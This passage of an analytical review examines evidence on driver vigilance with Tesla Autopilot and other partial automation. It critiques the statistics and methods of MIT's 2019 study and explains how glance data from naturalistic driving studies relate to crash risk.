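Rei put the number of tricky situations at 8,682, but the paper's abstract gives 8,729. The extra 47 are probably cases in which the car, not the driver, ended the automated driving. MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) reports 7,869 early reactions, 813 other corrections by drivers and 47 by the vehicle. The first two numbers add up to 8,682, and adding the 47 gives 8,729. The 90.6% also fits only the smaller total, since 7,869 is 90.1% of 8,729.

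Another report on the MIT data supports this reading. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, the car initiated about 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements. That would be about 95 of the 18,928. If about half of those were tricky, as among disengagements in general, the car would have initiated close to 47 tricky disengagements.

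MobileSyrup wrote that 7,869 "drivers" reacted early, but the number refers to events in 21 cars. It also described all of the remaining 813 cases as rapid corrections, but more than half belong in the "other" category.

### What zero failures can rule out

Finding no failures does not mean that the true failure rate is zero. If a driver fails in a tricky situation with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data is the one that makes this chance 5%:

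$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 8,682 cases, it gives an upper bound of about 1 failure in 2,900.

The cases are not independent, however, because each car contributed an average of 413. Many owners drive the same route to work every day and meet the same difficult curve hundreds of times. A commenter on Rei's post, who described taking part in the study, recognized their commute in an animation of the trips. They had learned that Autopilot handled some situations poorly, such as coming over the crest of a hill, and said these accounted for many of the disengagements. A driver who takes over at the same crest every morning knows that spot well, so each takeover there is not new evidence of vigilance.

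If the correlation between one driver's cases is 0.01, the correction for repeated measurements described earlier reduces the 8,682 cases to the equivalent of about 1,700 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 570. If the correlation is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 206, and the bound rises to about 1 in 70. The correlation cannot be estimated from these data because there were no failures to compare between drivers.

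Another way to assess the result is to count drivers instead of situations. Suppose that each of the 21 cars had one main driver, and that some Autopilot users are careless enough that a year of recordings would show at least one late response. Even if none of 21 randomly chosen drivers were this careless, such people could still make up as much as 13% of all users. The researchers acknowledged that a minority who use the system incorrectly could be large enough to offset the vigilance of the majority across the whole fleet.

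Even at the most favorable bound, a large fleet could have many failures. Drivers met a tricky situation about once every 9.2 miles of daytime Autopilot driving, so 1 failure in 2,900 situations would be about one every 27,000 miles. At that rate, there would be nearly 38,000 late or missed responses in a billion miles, the distance driven on Autopilot since 2015 according to the paper, though many might have no consequences.

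The Drive notes that the dataset contained no crashes. By the rule of three, 112,427 miles without a crash exclude only crash rates above about one per 37,500 miles. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* reports one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022. If the true rate had been ten times as high, the MIT cars would still have had a 79% chance of finishing the study without a crash. Showing that crashes are no more frequent than Tesla's figure would take about 14.5 million miles without one, about 130 times as many as the study had. The researchers warned that their findings could not be used to infer safety.

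### Hazards that the driver never noticed

The gap in disengagement records mentioned earlier is a more serious problem than sample size. When a driver misses a hazard and Autopilot handles it, there is no disengagement to annotate. Suppose a driver meets 100 situations that Autopilot might not handle, takes over in time in 90, and is looking at a phone during the other ten. If Autopilot handles those ten, the driver scores 100% despite missing ten hazards.

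An unnoticed hazard would appear in the study as a failure only if Autopilot also failed to handle it. If Autopilot fails in a share *f* of the situations that drivers miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/*f* missed situations. If *f* is 1 in 100, drivers could have missed up to about 300 tricky situations, or 3% of the total including the missed ones. If *f* is 1 in 1,000, they could have missed up to about 3,000, or roughly a quarter. Nobody can calculate *f* from the disengagements, because in most cases the driver acted before it was clear what Autopilot would do.

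The paper lists as a limitation that its findings leave out challenging scenarios that did not lead to a disengagement. This omission affects the main claim more than a typical limitation would, because detecting critical signals is half of the definition of functional vigilance, and the study mostly excluded cases in which drivers failed to detect one.

The 47 cases in which the car apparently ended the automated driving are less affected, because the driver did not choose the moment. It is encouraging if drivers responded in time in all 47, as the abstract implies. But even if the cases are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 6%, or 1 in 16. The car also alerts the driver when it gives up control, so these cases do not test whether drivers notice a hazard on their own.

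The analysis also excluded night driving. One tricky disengagement per 9.2 miles implies about 80,000 miles of daytime Autopilot driving, so nearly 30% of the Autopilot miles were probably at night. The daytime results may not apply at night, because darkness gives drivers less time to see a stopped vehicle and may make them sleepier. The fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, for example, happened at night.

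This method also departed from the program's original aim, which Fridman and colleagues described in 2017 as analyzing whole trips. The 2019 team could have used the continuous recordings to look for hazards between disengagements too. Those hazards would have been much harder to judge, because without a disengagement there is no obvious moment to start watching.

### How reliable were the coders' judgments?

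The abstract describes the annotation as subjective. Coders could see from the video when the driver took over and what was on the road, but not why the driver acted. Someone who takes over to leave the highway just before a sharp curve may appear to have anticipated trouble with the curve. Such coincidences would inflate the 90.6% figure.

It is also difficult to tell whether a driver responded late when nothing bad happened. Coders who have just watched a car pass safely through a curve may consider the driver's response timely even if the margin was small. Having several coders agree on a label removes individual mistakes but not a bias they share.

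Random coding errors would weaken the conclusion less than selecting cases by disengagement does. If coders recognized only half of the late responses, the upper bound on the failure rate, assuming independent cases, would double from 1 in 2,900 to about 1 in 1,450, which is still low. A shared tendency to judge a response timely whenever the outcome was safe is more worrying, because coders might then record no failures however many cases they watched.

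### Were the drivers unusually careful?

The Drive's Edward Niedermeyer objected that the participants were not typical drivers. MIT recruited on online forums, including the Tesla Motors Club, where many people admire the company and some own its shares. He argued that such volunteers would probably drive especially carefully in a study that might help Tesla's reputation. The researchers acknowledged that Tesla owners tend to be comfortable with technology and that the sample had no high-risk groups such as teenagers.

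Recruiting drivers this way makes it unsafe to generalize to all Autopilot users, but the direction of the bias is less clear than Niedermeyer suggests. Enthusiasts may know more about the system's limits, but they may also trust it more. The Slashdot commenter contacted MIT after finding a flyer at a Tesla service center in Watertown, Massachusetts. A flyer like that would attract owners interested in research, whether or not they are fans of Tesla.

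Niedermeyer also objected to how MIT screened and trained the people who borrowed its cars. That is a reasonable concern about the filming program as a whole, but it should matter less here, because Electrek says the Autopilot recordings came from owners.

Other readers thought the cameras would make drivers more attentive. The commenter, whose car had cameras from September 2016, reported remembering them and paying extra attention only about 1% of the time. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but the later MIT glance research also suggests that the cameras had little effect. Owners who were trying hard to look attentive would probably not have looked down or at the center stack for more than two seconds as often as those in the program did.

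The age of the cars also limits the findings. Rei pointed out that most of the miles were driven with older software, and that fewer than a quarter of the cars had even second-generation hardware when Tesla was already introducing the third. Later versions needed less help from the driver in some situations, and the researchers' explanation for their results implies that this might have made drivers less vigilant.

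### Did Autopilot's mistakes keep drivers alert?

The researchers offered two possible explanations for the apparent vigilance. The first was that drivers could try Autopilot on many kinds of roads, and so learned where it worked badly. The second was that drivers had to deal with a tricky situation every 9.2 miles, so they never went long enough without problems to stop expecting them. The researchers thought the second might matter more, and suggested that a system that makes its flaws clear might work better with people than a nearly perfect one.

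The imperfection explanation fits the laboratory research on complacency, which also predicts that people will monitor a system more closely when they can see that it is unreliable. Much of the discussion of the study understates this fit. Autonocast's *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, a podcast episode that Niedermeyer co-hosted, introduces the finding as one that "bucks all the existing research" on people and automation. Fridman (2019), in *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview with Tesla's chief executive, likewise said that the finding went against what many would predict from the literature.

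At 60 mph, one tricky situation every 9.2 miles is about one every nine minutes. The paper cites laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately made automation fail often, every 3.5 or 30 minutes, and contrasts them with real systems that may fail once in two weeks or less often. Autopilot drivers therefore dealt with problems about as often as people in the laboratory. They did not face the situation that worries safety researchers most, in which the automation works for weeks and then fails without warning.

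Visible flaws do not guarantee vigilance either. The paper cites an estimate that most people stop relying on automation once its reliability falls below about 70%, but it also notes that some people keep relying on it and that another researcher found complacency even at low reliability. The timing of failures may matter as well as their number. A driver who sees Autopilot struggle with the same curve every day may become very good at handling that curve without expecting trouble anywhere else.

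Niedermeyer's stronger objection to the exploration explanation was the first widely known fatal Autopilot crash, in which Joshua Brown's Tesla hit a truck turning across the road near Williston, Florida, in 2016. According to The Drive, the NTSB found that the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot would work contributed to the crash. The MIT researchers suggested that the same freedom might help drivers learn the system's limits. Both could be true, because exploring unsuitable roads may teach most drivers something useful and kill a few of them. A study of 21 cars, none of which crashed, can detect that learning but is very unlikely to detect an increase in fatal crashes.

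The study did not test either explanation directly. If Autopilot's imperfections keep drivers alert, the share of situations they anticipate should fall after a software update makes tricky situations rarer. It should also be lower after several hundred miles without one. Researchers could check both predictions by following the same owners through successive updates. This would reveal more than counting late responses, because drivers' reactions could slow long before any came too late.

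The Drive quotes Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and that the problem is complacency rather than a failure to understand Autopilot. Experienced users do much more of the driving, so their share of accidents alone does not show that experience makes people less careful. But Musk's description does not fit the idea that learning Autopilot's limits is enough to keep a driver vigilant.

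### Publication and publicity

Much of the criticism was about the MIT team's decision to release the paper on the university's website without peer review. The press soon covered it. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that Fridman submit the paper for peer review. According to The Drive, he responded by blocking her on Twitter. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor then at Duke University, criticized the methods and the small sample and called the study "deeply flawed." The paper later disappeared from MIT's website.

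Musk quoted part of the abstract on Twitter without the researchers' caveats. Some coverage also greatly overstated the amount of data. A Teslarati article, quoted in the forum thread *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, described the data as coming from more than a billion miles of driving, about 3,000 times the distance the study cars covered. The forum member who pointed out the mistake preferred the paper itself, which was clear about its limits.

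Niedermeyer accused the researchers of setting out to show that Autopilot could be safe and enjoyable, partly because the filming program described its aims in similar terms. The article also disclosed that Fridman had blocked Niedermeyer on Twitter, that the block had affected Niedermeyer's view of the work, and that Fridman had not been given space to respond.

Fridman addressed some of these suspicions when he introduced the interview with Musk, which Tesla had proposed after the paper came out. He said that Tesla had never funded the research, that he had never owned a Tesla or Tesla stock, and that he had full control over the questions and what to publish. During the interview, he raised the criticism that the study covered only a small subset of drivers and asked whether the results would hold more broadly.

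Musk replied that the question would soon be moot because Autopilot was improving so fast. He predicted that human intervention would make the car less safe by the following year at the latest, and said he would be shocked if it didn't. More than seven years later, Tesla still requires drivers to supervise Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so their vigilance still matters.

Unlike Musk, Fridman expected monitoring drivers with a camera to be useful in both the short and the long term. The paper also cautioned against taking its results to mean that such monitoring was unnecessary. These positions make it hard to dismiss the study as advertising for Tesla, but they do not address the criticisms of its methods. Peer reviewers would probably have asked for a weaker claim about cases in which nobody took over.

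### Do the later glance findings contradict the study?

Two years later, MIT researchers found in data from the same filming program that owners looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. In the interview with Musk, Fridman had described the drivers in the earlier study as "present, looking at the road to take over control." The two descriptions could both be true, since a driver can look away for longer and still respond in time.

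Whether drivers are vigilant enough depends on how much warning they get of a hazard. Suppose a driver needs two seconds to respond after looking up. If a curve comes into view eight seconds before the driver has to act, the driver can look away from the road for the first six and still respond in time. If a car ahead swerves to reveal a stopped vehicle with only four seconds left, the longest safe glance away is two seconds. Drivers who take more three-second glances away from the road would handle the curve as well as before but be in greater danger from the stopped vehicle.

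Many of the tricky situations in the 2019 study were probably more like the curve. Drivers acted early in nine out of ten, which they could do only if they saw the problem coming or remembered it from earlier trips. Longer glances would make little difference to the results in such situations but could matter a great deal in rare, sudden ones.

The 2019 team examined takeovers in difficult situations and measured whether drivers responded in time, whereas the glance researchers excluded critical takeovers and measured where drivers looked. The glance findings therefore do not refute the claim that drivers respond in time, but they do rule out the broader claim that Autopilot leaves drivers' visual attention unchanged.

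Researchers could test the two ideas together because cameras in the MIT cars filmed the driver and the road at the same time. Coders would first have to find curves, merging vehicles and stopped cars in the road video without knowing whether the driver took over. They could then check where the driver was looking when each hazard came into view and how much time remained when the driver looked up.

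## Can crash risk be worked out from where drivers look?

Crash risk can be only partly worked out from where drivers look. Researchers have used recordings of manual driving to estimate how much more likely people are to crash while looking away. But partial automation handles many of the situations in which a distracted driver would have crashed, and it misses others. To turn glances into crash risk, researchers also need to know how often the car leaves a hazard to the driver, and videos of a few dozen people contain too few of those hazards to estimate that.

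### Comparing crashes with ordinary driving

The best-known estimate comes from the 100-Car study, in which Virginia Tech filmed everyday driving in a metropolitan area. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) compared the study's crashes and near-crashes with ordinary driving. In a near-crash, someone avoids a collision only by braking or swerving hard.

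For each event, the researchers added up how long the driver looked away from the road ahead between five seconds before the conflict began and one second after. They did the same for 5,000 six-second stretches of ordinary driving. They left out events that were not the filmed driver's fault and those in which another car hit the driver's car from behind. The odds ratios below compare each amount of looking away with not looking away at all. Because crashes and near-crashes are rare, an odds ratio of 2 means that a crash or near-crash is about twice as likely.

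| Total time looking away in six seconds | Odds ratio, all glances | Odds ratio without mirror and traffic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 1.31 (0.91 to 1.89) | 1.13 (0.67 to 1.92) |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13) | 1.12 (0.79 to 1.59) |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.31) | 1.14 (0.79 to 1.65) |
| 1.5 to 2.0 s | 1.26 (0.89 to 1.79) | 1.41 (0.98 to 2.04) |
| More than 2.0 s | 2.19 (1.72 to 2.78) | 2.27 (1.79 to 2.86) |

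NHTSA drew on studies like this one when it set a two-second limit for a single glance in its 2013 guidelines for in-car displays. But Klauer and colleagues measured total time looking away, so three glances of 0.8 seconds count the same as one of 2.4 seconds. The results also don't show that danger begins at two seconds. The odds ratio starts to rise somewhat earlier when the mirror and traffic checks are excluded, and the last row combines drivers who looked away for 2.1 seconds with drivers who looked away for all six seconds.

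The result depends on which stretches of ordinary driving are used for comparison, as it does in studies of automation. Klauer and colleagues took more stretches from cars that had been in more crashes, near-crashes and minor incidents, and none from cars that had been in no such events. The drivers with the most inattention-related events also did other things most often during ordinary driving, so a comparison with average drivers would probably have given a higher odds ratio.

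The estimated risk of driving while drowsy can depend heavily on the baseline. Klauer and colleagues put it at four to six times the normal level. A later reanalysis, *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, compared each event with ordinary driving in matched conditions and put the odds ratio at 38.7. The estimate for looking away for more than two seconds changed much less with the baseline. It was 1.6 with matched driving and 2.1 with randomly selected driving.

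SHRP2, a far larger project, later recorded more than 3,000 people in six US states over about 50 million miles. In *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015) used it to study rear-end conflicts when the data file was 20% to 30% complete. For drivers who looked away for more than two seconds in the same six-second window, they found an odds ratio of 2.1 compared with matched driving (interval 1.2 to 3.6) and 2.0 compared with random driving.

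The full SHRP2 data showed a similar pattern for more serious crashes. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), Dingus and colleagues analyzed 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage, and left out near-crashes. Activities that take the eyes off the road, such as using a handheld phone or a touchscreen menu, more than doubled the risk compared with "model driving," in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Ordinary driving includes plenty of distraction, so a comparison with model driving tends to give higher estimates.

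Distraction was a factor in 68.3% of the crashes studied in Dingus's *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, according to a summary of the paper. But drivers were doing something distracting more than half of the time overall, so finding that a driver was distracted before a crash is, on its own, weak evidence that distraction caused it.

### Why the timing of a glance matters

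Victor and colleagues found that only four drivers (9%) in the SHRP2 rear-end crashes kept their eyes on the road ahead for the whole 12 seconds before impact, but drivers did so in only 12% of the matched stretches of ordinary driving. The drivers who crashed differed mainly in when they looked away. Drivers who looked away throughout the period from three seconds to one second before the impact or closest approach had 5.9 times the odds of a crash or near-crash compared with drivers who watched the road throughout it. Knowing whether drivers had looked away earlier did little to improve the prediction of crashes and near-crashes.

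In many of the crashes Victor and colleagues studied, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and looked back too late to avoid a collision. Drivers seldom looked away while the gap was already closing. They usually chose a moment that seemed safe, and then the car ahead braked unexpectedly. Often a queue was forming in front of that car, where the driver behind could not see it.

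Whether a glance away from the road leads to a crash depends on how long it lasts and how fast the gap to the car ahead closes. A long glance may be harmless if the gap closes slowly, but even a short one can lead to a crash if the car ahead brakes hard. Most of the crashes involved glances of less than two seconds, because short glances are so much more common. A rule against glances over two seconds would therefore not prevent most of these crashes, even though longer glances are more dangerous on average.

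A longer gap to the car ahead also helps. Drivers who were more than two seconds behind it when they looked away almost never crashed. ACC can keep such a gap. Reagan and colleagues cite field research in which drivers using ACC followed at longer distances and braked more gently, but also research in which ACC users did more secondary tasks.

Glances do not explain all of the risk that Victor and colleagues measured. Handling a phone or another portable device was about as risky as the time spent looking away would predict. Texting was riskier than that (odds ratio 5.6). Drivers talking on a phone had a much lower risk of a rear-end conflict (odds ratio 0.1, interval 0.01 to 0.7), although they looked away from the road ahead about as often as other drivers. More of their glances went to mirrors and windows and fewer to objects in the car, a difference that would not show up in a measure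 of only how long drivers look away.

These results cover rear-end conflicts, which make up about 29% of crashes, and most of the recorded crashes were minor. No impact changed a car's speed by more than about 8 meters per second (18 mph), so the results may be a poor guide to hitting a stopped car at 70 mph.

### Replaying crashes with different glances

An odds ratio describes the glances that drivers happened to take. To estimate what would happen if people looked away differently, researchers use counterfactual simulation, in which they replay a recorded conflict with someone else's glances. Bärgman, Lisovskaja and colleagues (2015), in *How does glance behavior influence crash and injury risk*, did this with 37 rear-end crashes and 186 near-crashes from SHRP2. The method has five steps:

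1. The researchers take the recorded speeds of both cars and the distance between them, and remove the driver's braking or swerving. From the moment the driver reacted, the simulated car keeps its speed.
2. They then have the simulated driver brake hard, at 8 meters per second squared. They repeat this for every tenth of a second at which braking could start, and calculate whether the cars collide and how fast.
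3. They find the moment when the gap is closing fast enough that the cars would collide within ten seconds at their current speeds. Up to then, they assume, the driver was looking around as usual.
4. They place glances from another condition, such as tuning a radio, across that moment at random, and work out how much of each glance remains.
5. The driver looks back at the road and brakes 0.4 seconds later. The results of step 2 show whether that is soon enough.

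For example, if a glance has 1.2 seconds left at the chosen moment, the driver brakes after 1.6 seconds. Weighting each possible delay by its probability gives the chance that this conflict ends in a crash. The same calculation with impact speeds gives the chance of a serious injury.

Long glances influence the fourth step out of proportion to their number. Suppose a driver looks away ten times, nine times for one second and once for six seconds. The long glance is only a tenth of the glances but takes up 40% of the time spent looking away, so a hazard that appears while the driver is looking away has a 40% chance of appearing during the long glance.

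Lee, Lee and colleagues applied this kind of simulation to 34 SHRP2 crashes and 2,475 routine braking events from another project. The simulated drivers crashed 2.85 to 5 times as often with the glances people make while tuning a radio as with the glances of normal driving. That increase applies only during the tuning, so if a driver spent 5% of the time on such tasks and nothing else changed, crashes would rise by about 9% to 20% overall.

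Assumptions about how drivers respond can affect crash estimates more than the glance data do. Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, used simulations to estimate how many crashes safety systems would prevent. The estimates changed greatly with the driver model but little with the glance distribution. They were comparing safety systems rather than distracting tasks, so their result does not contradict the radio-tuning one. However, precise glance measurements cannot make up for a poor assumption about what drivers do after they look up.

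### A simple estimate

The idea behind the fourth step also gives a formula that needs no recorded crashes. Suppose a driver begins *r* off-road glances per second, and *S(u)* is the share of glances that last longer than *u* seconds. A hazard then appears at a random moment. A glance that began *s* seconds earlier will continue for at least *t* more seconds only if its total length is at least *s* + *t*. Adding up over all possible starting times gives the chance that the driver will keep looking away for at least *t* seconds after the hazard appears:

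$$P(t) = r\int_0^\infty S(s+t)\,ds = r\int_t^\infty S(u)\,du$$

If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, in which short glances are common and long ones increasingly rare, this becomes

$$P(t) = r\,m\,e^{-t/m}$$

The time *t* is how long the driver can keep looking away after the hazard appears and still respond in time.

The next table uses six glances a minute and compares average glance lengths of 1.0 and 1.3 seconds. That difference is roughly the change reported for Tesla owners with Autopilot on.

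| Time the driver can afford to look away | Chance of looking up too late, 1.0 s average | Chance of looking up too late, 1.3 s average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1 s | 3.7% | 6.0% | 1.6 |
| 2 s | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.1 |
| 3 s | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.6 |
| 4 s | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.3 |

When a driver's response to a hazard can wait two seconds, lengthening the average glance away from the road by 30% doubles the chance of a late response. The driver spends 30% more time looking away, and a hazard that appears during that time is more likely to appear early in a long glance. The relative increase is largest for hazards that give the most warning, but drivers are also least likely to respond late to those hazards.

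The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. With an average of 1.3 seconds, the exponential distribution puts about 21% of glances over two seconds, close to the 22% of glances down or to the center stack lasting that long in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. But with an average of 1.0 second, it puts 14% over two seconds, far more than the 4% reported after the drivers had taken over. A distribution with fewer very long glances (a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2) would give a chance of about 0.55% for the shorter average and 1.5% for the longer one. The risk would be lower in both conditions, but it would nearly triple between them instead of doubling.

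The 100-Car odds ratio gives a much less alarming estimate. Suppose automation doubles the share of six-second periods in which a driver looks away for more than two seconds, from 10% to 20%. If such periods carry 2.19 times the normal risk, crashes and near-crashes rise by only about 11%. The odds ratio covers every kind of conflict, including the many in which the driver never looked away, while the formula covers only sudden hazards that a driver misses by looking up too late. Neither figure is a forecast for partial automation, because both assume the driver has to deal with every hazard.

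The formula also assumes that hazards appear without warning, which is often wrong. If it applied to the 8,682 difficult situations in MIT's 2019 Autopilot study, drivers should have responded late in 2.8% of them, or about 240. The researchers recorded no late responses, partly because drivers anticipated most of those situations.

### What changes when the car does the driving

Shutko and colleagues found that Tesla owners' glances with Autopilot on were somewhat like those of people tuning a radio, but the radio-tuning results do not apply directly to Autopilot because the simulated cars did not brake until the driver did. In most of the conflicts the car ahead was slowing down, which ACC is designed to handle. Simulations of SHRP2 rear-end crashes suggest that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking could offset almost all of the harm from longer glances with ACC and steering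 assistance on.

This is encouraging for hazards that the sensors detect. The driver is left with the others, such as a car stopped in the lane when the automation is going too fast to respond to it, as in the two BlueCruise crashes. A better way to write the risk is therefore

$$R = h \times q$$

where *h* is the number of hazards per million miles that the automation does not handle, and *q* is the chance that the driver responds too late to one of them. In manual driving, *h* includes every hazard. With the automation on, it includes the hazards that the system misses and any that it creates, for instance by steering toward a barrier.

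If *q* doubles from 1.4% to 2.8%, the automation must handle slightly more than half of all hazards on its own to keep the risk unchanged. Even that may not be enough, because the hazards it handles may be the ones drivers would have handled anyway. Suppose that, in every 100 hazards, 50 allow the driver to look away for three more seconds and 50 allow only one more second. The table shows how many late responses to expect if the automation handles one group or the other.

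| | Late responses to 3-second hazards | Late responses to 1-second hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 0.25 | 1.84 | 2.1 |
| Automation handles the 3-second hazards | 0 | 3.01 | 3.0 |
| Automation handles the 1-second hazards | 0.65 | 0 | 0.6 |

In both cases the automation removes half of the hazards and the driver takes the same longer glances, but the number of late responses rises by 44% in one case and falls by 69% in the other. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the driver's glances which result to expect.

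The second case may be closer to how these systems work in traffic, since ACC reacts quickly when the car ahead brakes. A stopped car on an open highway is often visible for longer. But the formula assumes that drivers notice a hazard as soon as they look up, and the San Antonio driver looked ahead three times in the last five seconds without reacting.

A driver who is supervising may also need longer to respond. Bärgman and colleagues used 0.4 seconds because that was the median in the recorded crashes, where the driver was already steering and controlling the speed. People using Super Cruise with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering after it disengaged. If a hazard leaves four seconds to act, a driver who needs 0.4 seconds can look away for up to 3.6 seconds and still respond in time, while one who needs 2.4 seconds can look away for only 1.6. With glances averaging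 1.3 seconds, the chance of a late response rises from 0.8% to 3.8%. The real difference is probably smaller, because Super Cruise was still centering the car.

However, if drivers take their longest glances on easier roads, where *h* is lowest, multiplying an average *h* by an average *q* overestimates the risk. A fair comparison with manual driving needs *h* and *q* from the same roads.

### The term that video studies can supply

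We can learn a good deal about *q* from naturalistic studies, which measure how often and how long drivers look away, whether they look up when traffic gets heavier, and how quickly they take over after an alert. But glance lengths from quiet moments are only a proxy for where drivers were looking when a hazard appeared.

On-road studies provide very little information about *h*, the rate at which drivers meet hazards that Autopilot does not handle. Tesla reports one Autopilot crash per 4.85 million miles. If all of these crashes happened because drivers responded too late to such hazards, and every late response led to a crash, then a *q* of 2.8% (the share of hazards that get a late response) would mean that drivers meet one about every 135,000 miles. The MIT study covered fewer Autopilot miles than that, so on average it would have recorded fewer than one. If the real *q* is lower, the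 hazards must be more frequent to produce the same number of crashes, but a study of this size would still record only a few.

Changes in *h* can also hide changes in *q*. If a software update halves the number of hazards that the car misses and drivers respond by looking away much more, the crash rate could stay the same. Crashes could even fall while drivers become less attentive, as long as the automation improves faster than their supervision declines.

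### Checking against crashes

Crash records measure the product of the two terms directly, but the effect of partial automation is hard to isolate in them. Reagan and colleagues cite a series of studies, several by IIHS and the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute, in which cars with crash avoidance features had significantly fewer crashes than cars without them. This held for features that warn the driver, intervene, or help the driver see at night. Reagan and colleagues group ACC and partial automation separately, as features carmakers designed mainly for comfort and convenience.

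Cars with partial automation usually also have automatic emergency braking, which works even when the partial automation is off. If these cars crash less than older or cheaper versions of the same model, the braking system may be the reason.

Insurance claims and police reports also rarely show whether the automation was on, so researchers often have to compare all driving in equipped cars with all driving in other cars. Suppose owners use the automation for 10% of their miles, on highways where crashes are half as frequent as on average. If the automation had no effect on risk, those miles would account for 5% of the owners' crashes. If it doubled the risk while it was on, their total crashes would rise by only 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 6,600 crashes in each group of cars, even if the drivers and roads were otherwise identical. A study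 that finds no difference between the groups could therefore miss a large effect on crash risk while the automation is on.

Manufacturers know when the automation was on, so they can calculate crashes per mile for those miles alone. But differences between roads can distort comparisons with miles driven with it off, as they do with glances. Suppose highways have one crash per four million miles and other roads have one per million, whether or not the automation is on.

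| | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 90% | 3.25 |
| Automation off | 40% | 7.0 |

The automation appears to prevent more than half of all crashes, even though it prevents none. Differences in driver age, car age, weather and the definition of a crash can also distort the comparison. Tesla's per-mile figure is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the comparison covers similar cars and drivers on similar roads.

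Unlike these statistics, crash investigations can establish what the driver was doing. Reagan and colleagues cite several federal investigations of fatal crashes in which inattention while using partial automation played a major role. These confirm that, as the formula assumes, a car can miss a hazard and its driver can respond too late or not at all. But investigators choose crashes because they are serious, and they do not examine trips on which a driver looked away and the car stopped by itself.

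NHTSA's count of 20 crashes in Teslas that already had the 2023 recall update has a similar limitation. Even if the agency knew the miles driven on each type of road, it would need to know where drivers were looking, because crashes could drop either because drivers supervised the car better or because the car left them fewer hazards to handle.

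## What do on-road and fleet studies fail to see?

Most of what researchers know about how people supervise partial automation in everyday driving comes from small groups of volunteers who know they are being filmed. Coders have trouble seeing where these drivers are looking after dark, and they often code only the seconds around an alert or a takeover. Carmakers' logs cover far more drivers, but they usually contain less about each one, and outsiders can seldom check them.

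### Half a million seconds from 29 people

Reagan and colleagues analyzed 138.8 hours of driving in the Volvo trials, coded once a second. That is almost 500,000 observations, but they come from only 29 people. For *k* drivers with *m* observations each, the correction for repeated observations used earlier leaves the equivalent of this many independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between observations of the same driver:

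$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

As *m* grows, the result approaches *k*/*ρ* and then stops rising. The table shows this for ten drivers.

| Seconds of video per driver | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 20 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

A correlation near 1 between observations of the same driver is realistic for settled habits, such as whether a Tesla owner holds the wheel with Autopilot on. Ten owners therefore provide only about ten independent observations of how common such a habit is, no matter how long they are recorded.

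Comparing each driver's assisted and manual driving removes differences in their usual behavior, but the automation may also affect some people more than others. The standard error of the average effect is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{km}}$$

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the effect between drivers and *σ* reflects the random variation within each driver's data. More video reduces only the second term. Suppose that automation raises the time spent looking away by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between drivers. Even with unlimited video of ten drivers, the margin of error would be 5.7 points either way, so the researchers could not rule out zero. With 40 drivers it would be 2.6.

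One driver can also produce most of a group's result. In the second half of the month, Volvo group C drove for 8.2 hours with adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone and had both hands off the wheel for 0.3% of that time, or about a minute and a half. One driver accounted for 87% of this hands-off time. The odds ratio for hands-off driving compared with the first half was 2.62, with an interval from 0.10 to 70.3.

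Recruiting more drivers is the best remedy, even if each one provides less video. Researchers with few drivers can still use a model in which the effect of automation varies from person to person, and repeat the analysis leaving out a different driver each time. Ebel and colleagues could do neither with the Mercedes data because they could not identify drivers. They grouped their touchscreen sequences into 2,755 trips, so their model treats two trips by the same person as unrelated.

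### Missing and ambiguous video

In the Tesla reminder study, Mueller and colleagues could not code every behavior in every epoch. Darkness made the video harder to read, and sunglasses hid the driver's eyes. They had the most trouble with the epochs that matter most for safety:

| Epochs | Number | Missing glance data | Missing hand data | Missing data on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts only | 3,786 | 1,229 (32%) | 704 (19%) | 586 (15%) |
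| Escalated alerts | 72 | 42 (58%) | 26 (36%) | 23 (32%) |
| Lockouts (also counted as escalated) | 16 | 11 (69%) | 7 (44%) | 7 (44%) |

The third of epochs that nobody could code may differ from the rest. In the coded epochs, drivers spent 77% of the time before a first-stage alert looking at the road, mirrors and windows. If the figure was 60% in the uncoded epochs, the overall average would be about 71%. With no assumption about the uncoded epochs, the average could be anywhere from 52% to 84%.

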